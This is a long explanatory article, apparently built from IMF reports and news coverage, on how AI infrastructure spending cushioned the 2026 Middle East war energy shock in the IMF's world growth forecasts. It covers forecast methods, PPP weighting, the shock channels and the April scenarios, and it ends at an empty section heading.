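# How AI investment offset the 2026 Middle East war energy shock in the IMF's growth forecasts

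## What the IMF said in October 2026, and how to read its forecasts

On October 13, 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to its 191 member countries and monitors the world economy, forecast that world output would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. A war in the Middle East had begun at the end of February, the fighting had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main sea route for Gulf oil, and crude cost more than $100 a barrel. In *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, a Reuters report from the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, Lawder (2026) explained that growth held up because strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock. AI investment means spending on data centers, on the chips, servers and networks inside them, and on the power equipment that serves them.

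AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) used a weaker verb, reporting that AI had "helped cushion" the shock. This wording is consistent with other factors also helping and with some of the damage remaining.

Newsrooms also disagreed on whether 3.1 percent was good news. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) reported an upgrade from the IMF's July forecast of 3.0 percent. The Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026), reporting in Thai on the IMF's Bangkok press briefing, described the forecast as unchanged from April's 3.1 percent. The headline of 后's (2026) article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, described a decline from the previous year. All three were right because they measured from different starting points, and the claim about AI also depends on the starting point.

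### How the IMF arrives at a figure for the world

The forecast comes from the October 2026 issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (WEO), subtitled "Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices". The IMF's Executive Directors discussed it on September 28 and offered comments, but the views in it are those of IMF staff. The staff publish a full WEO every April and October, and shorter updates every January and July with new growth figures for two years and for selected economies only.

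IMF staff build the world growth forecast from country projections. According to the frequently asked questions on the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*, a team for each country makes its own projection, and methods can differ between countries. Staff then add up the projections and repeat the exercise until the results converge, because one country's imports are another's exports. If the team for the United States expects more purchases of servers, the teams for South Korea and Malaysia, which supply AI hardware, have reason to expect more sales. A total built this way has no separate entry for AI that a reader could subtract, so finding what growth would have been without AI requires a separate estimate, called a counterfactual.

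Adding up also requires weights, since a point of growth in India adds more to world growth than a point in Iceland. Each country's weight is its share of world output, and computing the shares requires converting every country's output into a common currency. Tim Callen (2018) explains the two usual ways to do this in *Purchasing Power Parity*, an article for the IMF's magazine. Market exchange rates are the rates at which currencies trade. The purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in two countries. If a hamburger costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, the PPP rate based on hamburgers alone is two dollars to the pound, whatever the market exchange rate is. The real calculation uses a wide range of goods and services.

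The choice between market and PPP exchange rates matters because haircuts, rents and other things that are not traded across borders tend to be cheaper in poorer countries. A dollar changed at the market rate buys more there, so PPP makes those economies look larger. Callen notes that the two rates differ by a factor of two to four for many emerging and developing countries. China and India make up a far larger share of the world total at PPP.

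In a hypothetical world of two economies, the rich one produces $100 and grows by 2 percent. The poorer one produces $50 at market rates, but $150 at PPP, and grows by 6 percent. At market rates, the rich economy has two thirds of the weight, so the world grows by 3.3 percent. At PPP, it has two fifths, so the world grows by 4.4 percent, even though neither economy produces any more.

The IMF's headline figure uses PPP weights. It also publishes a total at market exchange rates, weighting each country by a three-year average of its output in dollars. In the first chapter of its April report, the IMF (2026) projected growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 on the headline measure and 2.6 percent at market exchange rates. The World Bank computes world growth at market rates, according to the method note in its *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022), so a World Bank figure below the IMF's headline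 figure need not mean a more pessimistic forecast.

PPP rates are steadier than market rates and better reflect what people can buy, but they depend on price surveys conducted years apart, with estimates in between. Much of the AI spending happens in the United States, whose share of the world economy is smaller at PPP. In the two-economy example, an extra half point of growth in the rich country adds 0.33 percentage points to world growth at market rates but only 0.2 at PPP. The headline figure therefore probably gives less weight to the American part of the boom than a figure based on market rates would, and more weight to developments in China.

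### Why two shocks can cancel in output and still raise prices

On October 7, a week before the forecast came out, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva described the world economy as "pulled in two directions" by a negative energy supply shock and a positive demand shock from AI. IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026) reported the speech. The argument that AI investment offset the energy shock depends on these two standard economic terms.

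A supply shock makes goods scarcer or more expensive to produce. When the price of diesel jumps, for example, a trucking firm drops its least profitable trips and charges more for the rest. The war caused a supply shock on a world scale. In April, *Cushioning the Middle East War Shock* (Georgieva, 2026) estimated that it had cut the world's daily oil flow by about 13 percent and its flow of liquefied natural gas by about 20 percent. The price of Brent crude, the oil benchmark, had risen from $72 a barrel just before the war to a peak of $120.

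A demand shock is a sudden change in spending. For example, companies building data centers ordered far more memory chips than before, which gave chipmakers reason to produce more and charge more. Prices of memory and graphics chips rose sharply within a year and pushed up the prices of phones and laptops, according to *IMF首席經濟學家警告AI或無法遏制通脹*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 on research by Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's new chief economist, and two co-authors.

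In a combined example, again with invented numbers, more expensive energy cuts a country's output by 0.5 percent and raises its prices by 0.6 percent, while chip orders raise output by 0.5 percent and prices by 0.2 percent. Output is unchanged, but prices are 0.8 percent higher. The effects on output can cancel because they go in opposite directions, but both shocks push prices up. Tenreyro made this point at the Bangkok briefing, according to ThaiPublica.

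The October figures fit the pattern. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) gives world inflation as 4.1 percent in 2025, 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027. IMF staff attribute the 2026 rise mainly to energy and food, though they also noticed that memory chip costs were starting to show in consumer goods prices in some advanced economies, as 后 reports. The supply shock therefore seems to account for most of the extra inflation, and AI for a smaller part that has not yet been measured.

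A growth forecast of 3.1 percent does not mean that the world economy is nearly back to normal. The IMF does not expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2 percent in the United States and the euro area until mid-2028. Central banks can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, but that is much harder while prices are rising too fast.

AI could eventually become a positive supply shock if it lets firms produce more with the same workers and machines, though IMF staff leave open whether it will. Even then, inflation would not necessarily fall. Tenreyro and her co-authors argue that productivity gains in services tend to hold down domestic prices, while gains in export industries tend to raise domestic wages and, with them, demand for services in short supply.

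### What "offset" can mean

The statement that AI investment offset the energy shock can answer at least three questions, and the answers differ.

AI spending almost certainly made growth higher than it would have been without the boom. Lawder attributes the small upgrade since July largely to continued investment in AI infrastructure, which led the IMF to raise its forecasts for countries that build AI platforms and especially for those that supply the hardware. But this is little guide to the size of the effect, and the boom may have made up for only a fraction of the loss from the war.

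It is harder to show that AI spending raised growth above what the IMF expected before the war, because the boom was already under way. In January, Tobias Adrian and Gourinchas (2026), in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, described a surge in technology investment, and the forecast they presented included it. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) of the same month, technology investment was already offsetting the drag from changes in trade policy. Because the pre-war forecast counted this investment, AI spending can explain why growth stayed close to that forecast despite the war only if it exceeded what the country teams had assumed.

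By this test, the offset is incomplete. In April, the IMF calculated that it would have forecast 3.4 percent growth for 2026 without the war. In October, it forecast 3.1 percent, so any extra AI spending since April, combined with all other support, had not closed the gap.

AI spending can offset the war's effect on world growth but may do very little for the countries the war hurt most. The clearest case is low-income countries that import their energy and sell nothing to data centers. World growth is a weighted sum, so a gain in South Korea can balance a loss in an oil-importing African country even if no money passes between them. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) quotes the October report as saying that growth "is being reallocated across countries" according to their exposure to the war and to demand for AI.

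Much of the disagreement about the October claim goes away once people say which of these they mean. For example, an IMF economist can be right that AI held up world growth, and a finance minister can also be right that it did nothing for her country.

### The forecasts for 2026, round by round

The table gives the IMF's world growth forecasts at PPP weights, in percent. The January figures come from that month's update, the next two rows from the IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the July figures from the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), and the October figures from Xinhua. The preconflict forecast is the one the IMF says it would have published in April had there been no war. The reference forecast is the main forecast it did publish that month, which assumed a short war. In every other round the IMF calls its main forecast the baseline, but staff avoided the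 word in April because, according to that report's executive summary, it was too hard to settle on a consistent set of assumptions while events were moving.

| Forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2025, as estimated at the time | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January baseline | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Preconflict forecast (April) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Reference forecast (April) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
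| July baseline | 3.0 | 3.5 (average of 2024 and 2025) | 3.4 |
| October baseline | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The average in the July row is from the Irish Examiner's *IMF* (2026), a news report of September.

The first column changes very little, and some of the change may be rounding. The drop from 3.4 to 3.1 appears to be 0.3 percentage points, but the April text describes a near-term cut of 0.2. Both can be true if the unrounded figures were, say, 3.36 and 3.14. Similarly, the rise from 3.0 in July to 3.1 in October could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 points, so it is weak evidence for a headline about an upgrade.

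The IMF forecast growth of 3.1 percent in both April and October, but under different assumptions. In April it assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year and that oil would average $82 a barrel in 2026. By October it was assuming $95.74, with the strait still closed. A longer war and more expensive oil should have lowered the forecast, so the unchanged figure is the best evidence in the table that something was offsetting the shock. This doesn't establish that AI was the cause, since energy markets also adjusted better than many had feared.

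In October 2025 the IMF had also forecast 3.1 percent growth for 2026, according to Business Report's *Why the IMF is upgrading its global economic forecast for 2026* (2026). The good and bad news of the following twelve months therefore cancelled out completely relative to that forecast, though not relative to the preconflict one. But the good news included lower American tariffs as well as AI, so the comparison with October 2025 overstates AI's role.

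The IMF also revises its estimates for past years as national statistics come in. Its estimate of growth in 2025 rose from 3.3 percent in January to 3.4 in April and 3.5 in October, so the size of the slowdown in 2026 depends on which round of forecasts is used. The January figures showed no slowdown. The April figures imply a slowdown of 0.3 percentage points and the October figures one of 0.4, although the forecast for 2026 is 3.1 percent in both. Comparing October's forecast for 2026 with January's estimate for 2025 gives a slowdown of only 0.2 points, half the slowdown in the October figures.

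A slowdown should be measured using figures for both years from the same forecast round. The war's effect on growth is better measured by comparing forecasts for the same year, which fell from 3.4 percent before the conflict to 3.1 percent. That 0.3-point difference may understate the loss, because if 2025 was stronger than the IMF knew in April, the world economy may have entered the war with more momentum than the preconflict forecast assumed.

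## January and February 2026: an AI boom already in the forecast

The IMF published its last forecast before the war on January 19, 2026. Country teams had submitted their figures at the end of December, according to the transcript of the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026). The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in 2026, 0.2 percentage points more than it had forecast in October 2025. IMF staff assumed that oil would average $62.13 a barrel in 2026 and that energy prices overall would fall by about 7 percent.

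Adrian and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, wrote in their IMF article that the United States and China accounted for most of the improvement. AI was not necessarily the main reason. Staff raised the US forecast by 0.3 points, to 2.4 percent, because the third quarter of 2025 was stronger than they had expected and because activity would rebound after a federal government shutdown. A higher starting level also automatically raises the next year's average, which forecasters call carryover. Staff raised China's forecast by 0.3 points as well, to 4.5 percent, because of government stimulus and lower US tariffs under a one-year trade truce.

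AI figures in this account mainly through US growth in the third quarter of 2025, when output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. IMF staff estimated that a pickup in technology spending had added about 0.3 percentage points to average annualized US growth over the first three quarters of that year. The boom therefore helps more to explain why the January forecast was as high as 3.3 percent than why it had risen since October.

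### The size of the boom in January

Adrian and Gourinchas wrote in an article that US investment in information technology had reached its highest share of output since 2001, while manufacturing remained subdued. At the press conference, Gourinchas called the share an "all-time high". The written claim is probably more careful, because the same article describes the share as broadly similar to its level during the dot-com boom of 1995 to 2000.

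Another IMF comparison makes the AI boom look much smaller. In October 2025, Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported IMF data showing that AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4 percent of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent in the dot-com years. The two comparisons are compatible because the first measures the level of all information technology investment, including computers and software that firms would have bought anyway, while the second measures only the increase. Adrian and Gourinchas also note that the recent rise was gradual until 2025, when it sped up markedly.

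For 2026, staff expected the momentum in high-tech sectors to slow but still make up for some of the weakness elsewhere. Growth depends on how much spending changes from year to year, not on its level. If companies spent a hypothetical $400 billion on data centers one year and the same amount the next, that spending would add nothing to growth in the second year. So the January forecast included a high level of AI investment but a smaller contribution from it to growth than in 2025.

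Staff also expected the benefits to remain concentrated in North America and Asia. They saw signs that technology investment had helped Spain and the United Kingdom, on a smaller scale than in the United States, but expected the euro area as a whole to gain less than other regions.

### If AI raised productivity sooner

The January update included two estimates of how AI could move growth away from this path. Both are based on simulations that IMF staff ran for the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* using the Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, which divides the world economy into ten regions. The results are differences from the baseline, so an economy that is 0.3 percent larger than in the baseline at the end of the first year has grown by about 0.3 percentage points more that year.

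The IMF's favorable scenario assumes that several countries, above all the United States and China, invest modestly more in AI-specific capital (information processing equipment and software). It also assumes that productivity rises by about 0.8 percent worldwide over ten years as other businesses adopt AI, a gain at the low end of existing estimates. Countries gain more if they have more work that AI can automate and are better prepared to use it.

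World output is then about 0.3 percent higher in 2026, and global investment rises by an extra 1.5 percent over 2026 and 2027. The United States and China gain somewhat more than the euro area in the short term, and inflation hardly changes. The gain in world output grows to about 1.4 percent in the long run.

Little of the first-year gain can come from productivity. If the 0.8 percent arrived evenly, the first year would bring only 0.08 percent. Investment makes up roughly a quarter of world output, so an extra 1.5 percent of investment equals nearly 0.4 percent of output over the two years. In the short run, then, the scenario mostly shows the effect of companies spending more because they expect AI to pay off. It gives a rough estimate of how much a modest surge in AI spending beyond the baseline could add to world growth within a year.

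For the medium term, the January update gives a much wider range, an extra 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, depending on how fast firms adopt AI and how well countries prepare for it. IMF staff said these gains would also require enough electricity to keep AI from driving up energy prices, enough critical inputs, and programs for workers who have to change jobs.

In February, Georgieva (2026) used the top of that range in a Dubai speech, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness*, describing a productivity boost of up to 0.8 points a year, enough to lift world growth above its pre-pandemic pace. The IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), from later that month, gives the same upper figure. In October 2025, IMF staff had projected average growth of 3.2 percent for 2027 to 2030, compared with 3.7 percent before the pandemic. An extra 0.8 points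 would raise the projection to 4.0 percent, but an extra 0.1 would raise it only to 3.3. The 0.8 points a year is also easy to confuse with the model's 0.8 percent over ten years, a gain about a tenth as fast.

### If AI earnings disappointed

The IMF modelers' unfavorable estimate is a loss of 0.4 percent of world output in 2026. They assumed that investors would become more cautious for two years. US share prices fall modestly, partly because AI companies lose some value. Companies also pay more to borrow, because the gap between their interest rates and those on safe debt widens by half a percentage point in advanced economies and China, and by a full point in other emerging markets.

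In October, the modelers reported only the combined effect of this shock and higher interest rates on government debt. Together the two reduced world output by 0.6 percent and global investment by 3 percent in 2026. The 0.4 percent that staff quoted in January is presumably the part due to share prices and corporate borrowing.

In the model, investment falls because finance becomes more expensive, not because of a separate collapse in data center construction. Adrian and Gourinchas warned that losses would be larger if technology investment dropped sharply, productivity disappointed and share prices fell further, and that the United States and Asia would bear most of the damage. So the 0.4 percent loss reflects a moderate market correction, and a complete end to the AI boom would probably cause a larger loss. The 0.3 percent gain comes from extra investment and productivity, so the 0.4 percent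 loss is not simply that gain in reverse.

IMF staff described how the damage would spread. Technology companies would cut investment, and other firms would spend less on adopting AI. Some equipment would become obsolete before anyone made good use of it, and moving workers and capital to other industries would be costly. Households that had lost money on shares would spend less. Technology exporters would then receive fewer orders, and more expensive credit would spread the downturn to the rest of the world, including countries with little technology industry.

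Adrian and Gourinchas thought that US shares might be overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com years, since today's technology companies earn more. But the total value of US shares rose from 132 percent of annual output in 2001 to 226 percent in January 2026. A 10 percent fall would therefore erase wealth equal to about 23 percent of a year's output, as much as a 17 percent fall would have in 2001. Gourinchas also told reporters that foreigners own more US shares than they used to, so they would bear more of the loss.

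He was more worried about debt. The large technology companies had paid for much of their investment out of profits, but their planned spending far exceeded their cash flow, and some important AI firms are not publicly traded, which makes their borrowing harder to track.

### Why growth held up in 2025

The world economy had already come through one shock better than the IMF feared. In April 2025, after the United States announced large tariff increases, IMF staff forecast global growth of 2.8 percent for that year, but it turned out to be 3.4 percent. In a box in the IMF's April 2026 report, Chris Jackson used the same model to work out where the extra 0.6 percentage points came from.

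He began with the bad news that staff knew about in April 2025. In the model, the tariffs and the uncertainty around them, softened a little by new government spending in China and Germany, reduced 2025 growth by 0.6 percentage points. Developments after that date added 0.6 points, roughly offsetting the loss.

About a quarter of the later gain, or 0.15 points, came from tariffs doing less harm than staff had expected. The average US tariff rate implied by announced policy fell from about 25 percent to about 18 percent over the year, and importers actually paid much less. The remaining 0.45 points or so came from easier financial conditions, a weaker dollar, the US tax and spending law passed in July 2025, and AI investment.

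Jackson's text does not divide the 0.45 points among these causes. Its only figure for AI is an estimate that AI-related technology investment added 0.5 points to US growth in 2025. The United States produces roughly 15 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so this would add a little less than 0.1 points to world growth. Sales by Asian suppliers, which Jackson considered large, would add to that. The comparison is rough because the 0.45 points count only what changed after April 2025, while the US figure appears to cover the whole year. Still, it suggests that AI was one of several supports for world growth in 2025 and probably not far larger than the others.

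Jackson thought financial conditions might have eased partly because investors felt more optimistic about AI, in which case some of the support attributed to easy finance also came from AI. Growth in 2025 was also 0.2 percentage points higher than the IMF had forecast in October 2024, before the tariffs, and the factors in the model do not explain the difference.

He said AI adoption so far explains little of the recent improvement in US productivity growth. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 2020, up from 1.5 percent between 2009 and 2019. The IMF's April forecast includes spending on AI but no direct effect of AI on productivity.

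### Asian technology exports at the end of 2025

Much of the American spending went to Asia. Technology exports from Asian economies kept growing briskly through December 2025 while growth in their other exports slowed, according to the IMF's April report. US imports from China dropped sharply over the year, but imports from Taiwan and Vietnam rose.

These data overstate how much of the trade is due to AI. The IMF's definition of technology exports covers computers, their parts, and the whole customs category of electrical machinery, which includes phones and household electronics as well as chips. Tariffs had also led American companies to buy early and switch suppliers, which would have changed trade flows even if no new data centers had been built.

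The effect on output is easier to see in the revisions. Between January and April, IMF staff raised their estimate of 2025 growth in the advanced economies outside the Group of Seven and the euro area from 1.8 to 3.0 percent. This group includes Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, but also countries such as Australia and Switzerland that have little to do with AI hardware. Staff also raised their estimate of 2025 growth in world trade from 4.1 to 5.1 percent.

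A revision of 1.2 points is large for a year that has already ended, and chip and server exports are the most likely reason for much of it. Outdated estimates for some smaller exporters may also explain part of the revision, since the January round used new figures only for countries making up about 90 percent of world output and could have missed them. Either way, the January forecast probably understated how strongly the hardware boom was already lifting Asia's economies.

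The US economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.5 percent in the fourth quarter because of the shutdown. Technology spending remained strong but did little for American output, since so much of it was spent on imports. World growth still picked up to 3.9 percent.

### The last weeks before the war

In the January update, IMF staff listed an escalation in the Middle East among the risks to growth. When a journalist asked Gourinchas about possible US military action against Iran, he distinguished between a loss of Iran's own oil exports and a disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran exported about 1.6 million barrels a day, roughly 1.5 percent of world consumption. A disruption in the strait would also hold back other countries' oil and could raise prices much more. He presented such a disruption as a very adverse case, and the baseline did not include it.

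In February, IMF staff still expected US growth of about 2.4 percent in 2026, according to Jamaica Observer's *IMF says US policy shift will cut incomes poorest raise poverty* (2026). The concerns the newspaper reported were about tariffs and cuts to social programs. The IMF's *Staff Concluding Statement of the 2026 Article IV Mission* (2026), which gives the preliminary findings of its regular review of the United States, is dated February 25, three days before the war began.

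The growth forecasts already included the AI boom before the war began, both in January's 3.3 percent and in the preconflict 3.4 percent. But IMF staff had expected the boom to slow during 2026, so AI spending could exceed their assumptions just by slowing less than expected.

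## March and April 2026: the war and the first lower forecast

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched joint air strikes on Iran. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, soon almost stopped. In the March issue of its *Oil Market Report* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its member countries' emergency oil stocks, called the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

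About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, four fifths of it bound for Asia, according to the IEA's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This flow equals about 20 percent of the oil the world consumes, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Amid regional conflict, the Strait of Hormuz remains critical oil chokepoint*, and about 25 percent of the oil that travels by sea. The strait also carried almost 20 percent of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas (LNG), nearly all of it from Qatar.

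Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send some crude by pipeline to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, but before the war the IEA estimated the pipelines' spare capacity at only 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day. Qatar's LNG could leave only through the strait. With few tankers loading, storage tanks filled up and Gulf producers had to shut down wells. By mid-March they had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day.

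On March 11, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks. The April issue of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) put the supply loss at more than 360 million barrels in March and projected another 440 million for April, so the losses over the two months would total about twice the agreed release.

Brent crude peaked at $119 a barrel on March 10 and fell to about $92 within days. It then climbed again and ended March with its largest monthly gain on record. By April, refiners were paying close to $150 a barrel for some cargoes for quick delivery, while futures contracts, which set a price for later delivery, cost far less. A two-week ceasefire in early April brought some relief, but the United States then announced a blockade of ships using Iranian ports.

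Between August 2025 and March 2026, natural gas prices rose by 61 percent in Europe and 81 percent in Asia but by only 5 percent in the United States, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the first chapter of the April *World Economic Outlook*. American LNG plants were already running close to capacity, so companies could not export much more gas. Gas therefore stayed cheap in the United States, where much of the AI spending takes place.

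### From expensive energy to slower growth

Before IMF officials had a forecast, they used a rule of thumb to estimate the damage. In a March 9 speech, *Coping and Thriving in a Fluid World* (2026), Georgieva said that a 10 percent rise in oil prices lasting most of the year would add 0.4 percentage points to world inflation and reduce world output by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. By March 19, oil and gas prices had risen by more than 50 percent in a month, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). IMF spokesperson Julie Kozack told reporters that a year or more of oil above $100 could add up to two points to inflation and take one point off output, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF raises concern over global inflation output over Iran war* (2026). For a 50 percent rise, the rule gives an output loss of 0.5 to 1 percent, so Kozack's output figure was at the upper end.

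The rule combines several effects. Gourinchas (2026), in *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities*, separated them into three channels.

More expensive fuel raises the cost of transport, heating, chemicals and fertilizer, and later of food and manufactured goods. Wages do not rise at once, so households can buy less. *How the War in the Middle East Is Affecting Energy, Trade, and Finance* (Adrian, Azour and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect in fuel-importing countries to a large, sudden tax on income. But much of the money goes abroad, so the country's own government cannot spend it as it would ordinary tax revenue.

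Physical shortages add to the damage, since a factory that can't get a necessary input has to stop, however much it is willing to pay. Petrochemical plants in Asia cut production because they could not get enough raw material, and airlines canceled flights. The Gulf supplies much of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, so the war also threatened the AI hardware supply chain.

Workers ask for higher wages to recover lost purchasing power, and firms raise prices to cover higher costs. If both expect inflation to continue, each round of increases can lead to another. Central banks then have to raise interest rates, which reduces borrowing, investment and hiring.

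The IMF advised central banks to wait as long as people expected inflation to come down, because higher interest rates cannot produce more oil and the shock was already slowing the economy. Waiting becomes risky once expectations rise. If a central bank keeps its rate at 4 percent while expected inflation rises from 2 to 3 percent, the real cost of borrowing falls from 2 to 1 percent, which unintentionally stimulates demand. In April, Georgieva said that short-term inflation expectations had risen in the United States and the euro area but longer-term expectations had not moved.

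**Financial conditions.** Investors who fear a slump sell shares and risky bonds and buy safer assets, often US government debt. Companies and governments with weaker finances then pay more to borrow, and the dollar rises. When the IMF launched its April forecast on April 14, Gourinchas said that a stronger dollar raises inflation in other countries and makes dollar debts harder to service (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). By then the dollar had risen only modestly. Financial conditions had tightened somewhat but were still easy by historical standards.

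Only the commodity price channel was close to full strength in April. Much of the difference between the IMF's mild and severe cases depended on whether the other two channels would strengthen as well.

### How the shock compared with 2022 and 1974

The most recent precedent was 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy and food prices. World inflation reached its highest level since the 1970s, central banks raised interest rates together, and inflation came down without a recession. Gourinchas gave reasons why the outcome could be milder or harder this time.

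Inflation was already rising before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because supply chains had not recovered from the pandemic, employers were short of workers, and households and companies had plenty of cash. By 2026, labor markets were softer and those savings had returned to normal, so a modest energy shock should cause less inflation than in 2022.

But people still remembered the earlier price increases, so they might adjust their inflation expectations faster. Bringing inflation down could also eliminate more jobs than in 2022. The supply curve, which relates how much firms produce to what they charge, was unusually steep then because firms had reached the limits of what they could make. Weaker demand therefore mainly slowed price increases and hardly affected output. IMF staff estimated that the curve had since become much flatter, so weaker demand would mainly reduce production and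 employment.

With a flat supply curve, extra demand should also raise output more than prices. This would help AI investment support growth, though not in industries where capacity is short, such as memory chips.

Governments also had less money to spend than in 2022, because public debt had grown since then. That year, many of the countries that subsidized energy or capped its price spent 2 to 3 percent of their output on these measures, often with borrowed money, and found them hard to withdraw.

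Gourinchas also estimated that even if the fighting stopped that day, the average amount of oil missing from the market in 2026 would be comparable to that in the 1974 oil shock. But the amount of missing oil is a poor guide to the loss of growth, because the world now uses much less oil per unit of output and central banks are more willing to fight inflation than they were in the 1970s.

### Why poorer energy importers are more exposed

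More than 80 percent of countries import more oil than they export, and the poorer ones have fewer ways to absorb higher prices. Food makes up about 43 percent of consumption in low-income developing countries, 25 percent in emerging markets and 12 percent in advanced economies, according to Adrian and colleagues. If food prices rise by 10 percent, a household that keeps buying the same things spends 4.3 percent more in the average low-income country and 1.2 percent more in an advanced economy. About a third of the world's fertilizer shipments normally pass through the strait, which closed just as the Northern Hemisphere's planting season was beginning.

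Many poorer countries also have small reserves of foreign currency and pay high interest on new debt. A larger fuel bill uses up those reserves, and if the local currency falls as a result, the next shipment costs even more in local money. The government may then have to choose between fuel, food and debt payments. Some countries also receive less money from citizens working in the Gulf.

Richer buyers can outbid poorer ones for gas. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan together got almost two thirds of their LNG through the strait in 2025. Bangladesh generates half of its electricity from gas and Pakistan a quarter, so a missed shipment can cause power cuts and idle fertilizer plants as well as raise bills.

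The April forecast reflects these differences. IMF staff lowered their January forecasts for growth over 2026 and 2027 combined by 0.5 percentage points for low-income energy importers and by 0.2 points for advanced ones. They left their forecasts for energy exporters outside the conflict region unchanged or raised them. Although the United Kingdom is rich, they cut its forecast for 2026 alone by 0.5 points, partly because it relies heavily on gas and partly because its economy had been weak in late 2025.

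The largest losses in output were in the Gulf, where countries could not ship their oil to take advantage of higher prices. The IMF expected Iran's economy to shrink by 6.1 percent and lowered its 2026 growth forecast for the Middle East and North Africa by 2.8 percentage points, to 1.1 percent. Some of the damage would outlast any ceasefire. Georgieva said Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which produces 93 percent of the Gulf's LNG, could need three to five years to return to full capacity.

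### The four April figures

The preconflict forecast of 3.4 percent is a better baseline for measuring the war's effect than January's forecast of 3.3 percent, because it includes the strong data that came in after January.

For the reference forecast of 3.1 percent, IMF staff assumed that the war would last only a few more weeks and that energy prices would rise by 19 percent in 2026. They took their price assumptions, including the $82 average for oil, from futures markets as of March 10, when traders expected oil to become much cheaper within months.

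In the adverse scenario, oil prices from the second quarter are 80 percent higher than in the January forecast, and gas prices in Europe and Asia are 160 percent higher. Most of the increase disappears in 2027. Inflation expectations rise by up to half a point in advanced economies and 0.9 points in emerging markets other than China, and companies pay more to borrow. In the severe scenario, oil costs twice as much as in the January forecast and gas three times as much, and both stay that expensive through 2027. Inflation expectations and borrowing costs also rise further.

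| April 2026 case | Average oil price in 2026 and 2027 | World growth in 2026 and 2027 (percent) | World inflation in 2026 and 2027 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference forecast | $82, $76 | 3.1, 3.2 | 4.4, 3.7 |
| Adverse scenario | about $100, $75 | 2.5, 3.0 | 5.4, 3.9 |
| Severe scenario | about $110, $125 | about 2, 2.2 | 5.8, 6.1 |

IMF staff treat world growth below 2 percent as a global recession. Growth has fallen that low only four times since 1980, most recently during the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In a separate exercise based on past shocks, staff put the probability of growth below 2 percent in 2026 at 25 percent.

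The reference forecast already looked optimistic on the day it came out. Oil was close to $100 a barrel, and Gourinchas told reporters that the world was between the reference forecast and the adverse scenario, and moving closer to the adverse scenario with each day of disruption. An average of $82 was still possible, but only if prices fell soon. By mid-June, oil prices were below their peaks but still 30 percent above the prewar level, and the world economy appeared to be holding up, as Georgieva (2026) wrote in *Global Economy Endures War Shock—So Far*.

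### Country forecasts and model scenarios

The IMF produced its April preconflict and reference forecasts in the usual way, by combining its projections for individual countries. For the adverse and severe scenarios, staff instead fed higher energy prices, higher inflation expectations and tighter credit into a model of the world economy and calculated how far growth would differ from the January forecast.

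Country teams can account for details such as Japan's measures to limit energy costs or Saudi Arabia's pipeline to the Red Sea. A model represents such details more crudely, but it is quicker to rerun and lets economists change one assumption at a time. This makes it better for showing what each part of a shock contributes.

The adverse scenario's 2.5 percent growth is January's 3.3 percent forecast minus a loss of 0.8 points, not the reference forecast minus the effect of more expensive oil. The 0.6-point gap between the reference forecast and the adverse scenario therefore reflects a change of method and starting point as well as a worse war. Subtracting the same 0.8 points from the preconflict forecast would give growth of 2.6 percent.

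In the model, much of the lost growth also comes from the reaction to expensive energy. In the adverse scenario, energy prices account for just over half of the 0.8-point loss in 2026, and inflation expectations and financial conditions account for the rest. In the severe scenario, energy prices take 0.6 points off growth, and expectations and financial conditions take off another 0.7. Part of that loss arises because the modelers assumed central banks would focus on inflation and do less than usual to support output.

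Oil at $100 would therefore not have reduced growth to 2.5 percent by itself. If expectations and credit conditions had stayed stable, growth in the model would have fallen by a little over 0.4 points, to about 2.9 percent. This matters for interpreting October's forecast, which combined an oil price close to the adverse scenario's with much higher growth. The difference between 3.1 and 2.5 percent does not measure AI's contribution, because much of the damage in the adverse scenario came from reactions that might not occur.

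None of the April scenarios isolates the effect of AI either. Georgieva said they all started from the momentum of strong AI and technology investment. The modelers then varied energy prices, expectations and credit, but they did not include a scenario without the AI boom.

### Technology as a tailwind

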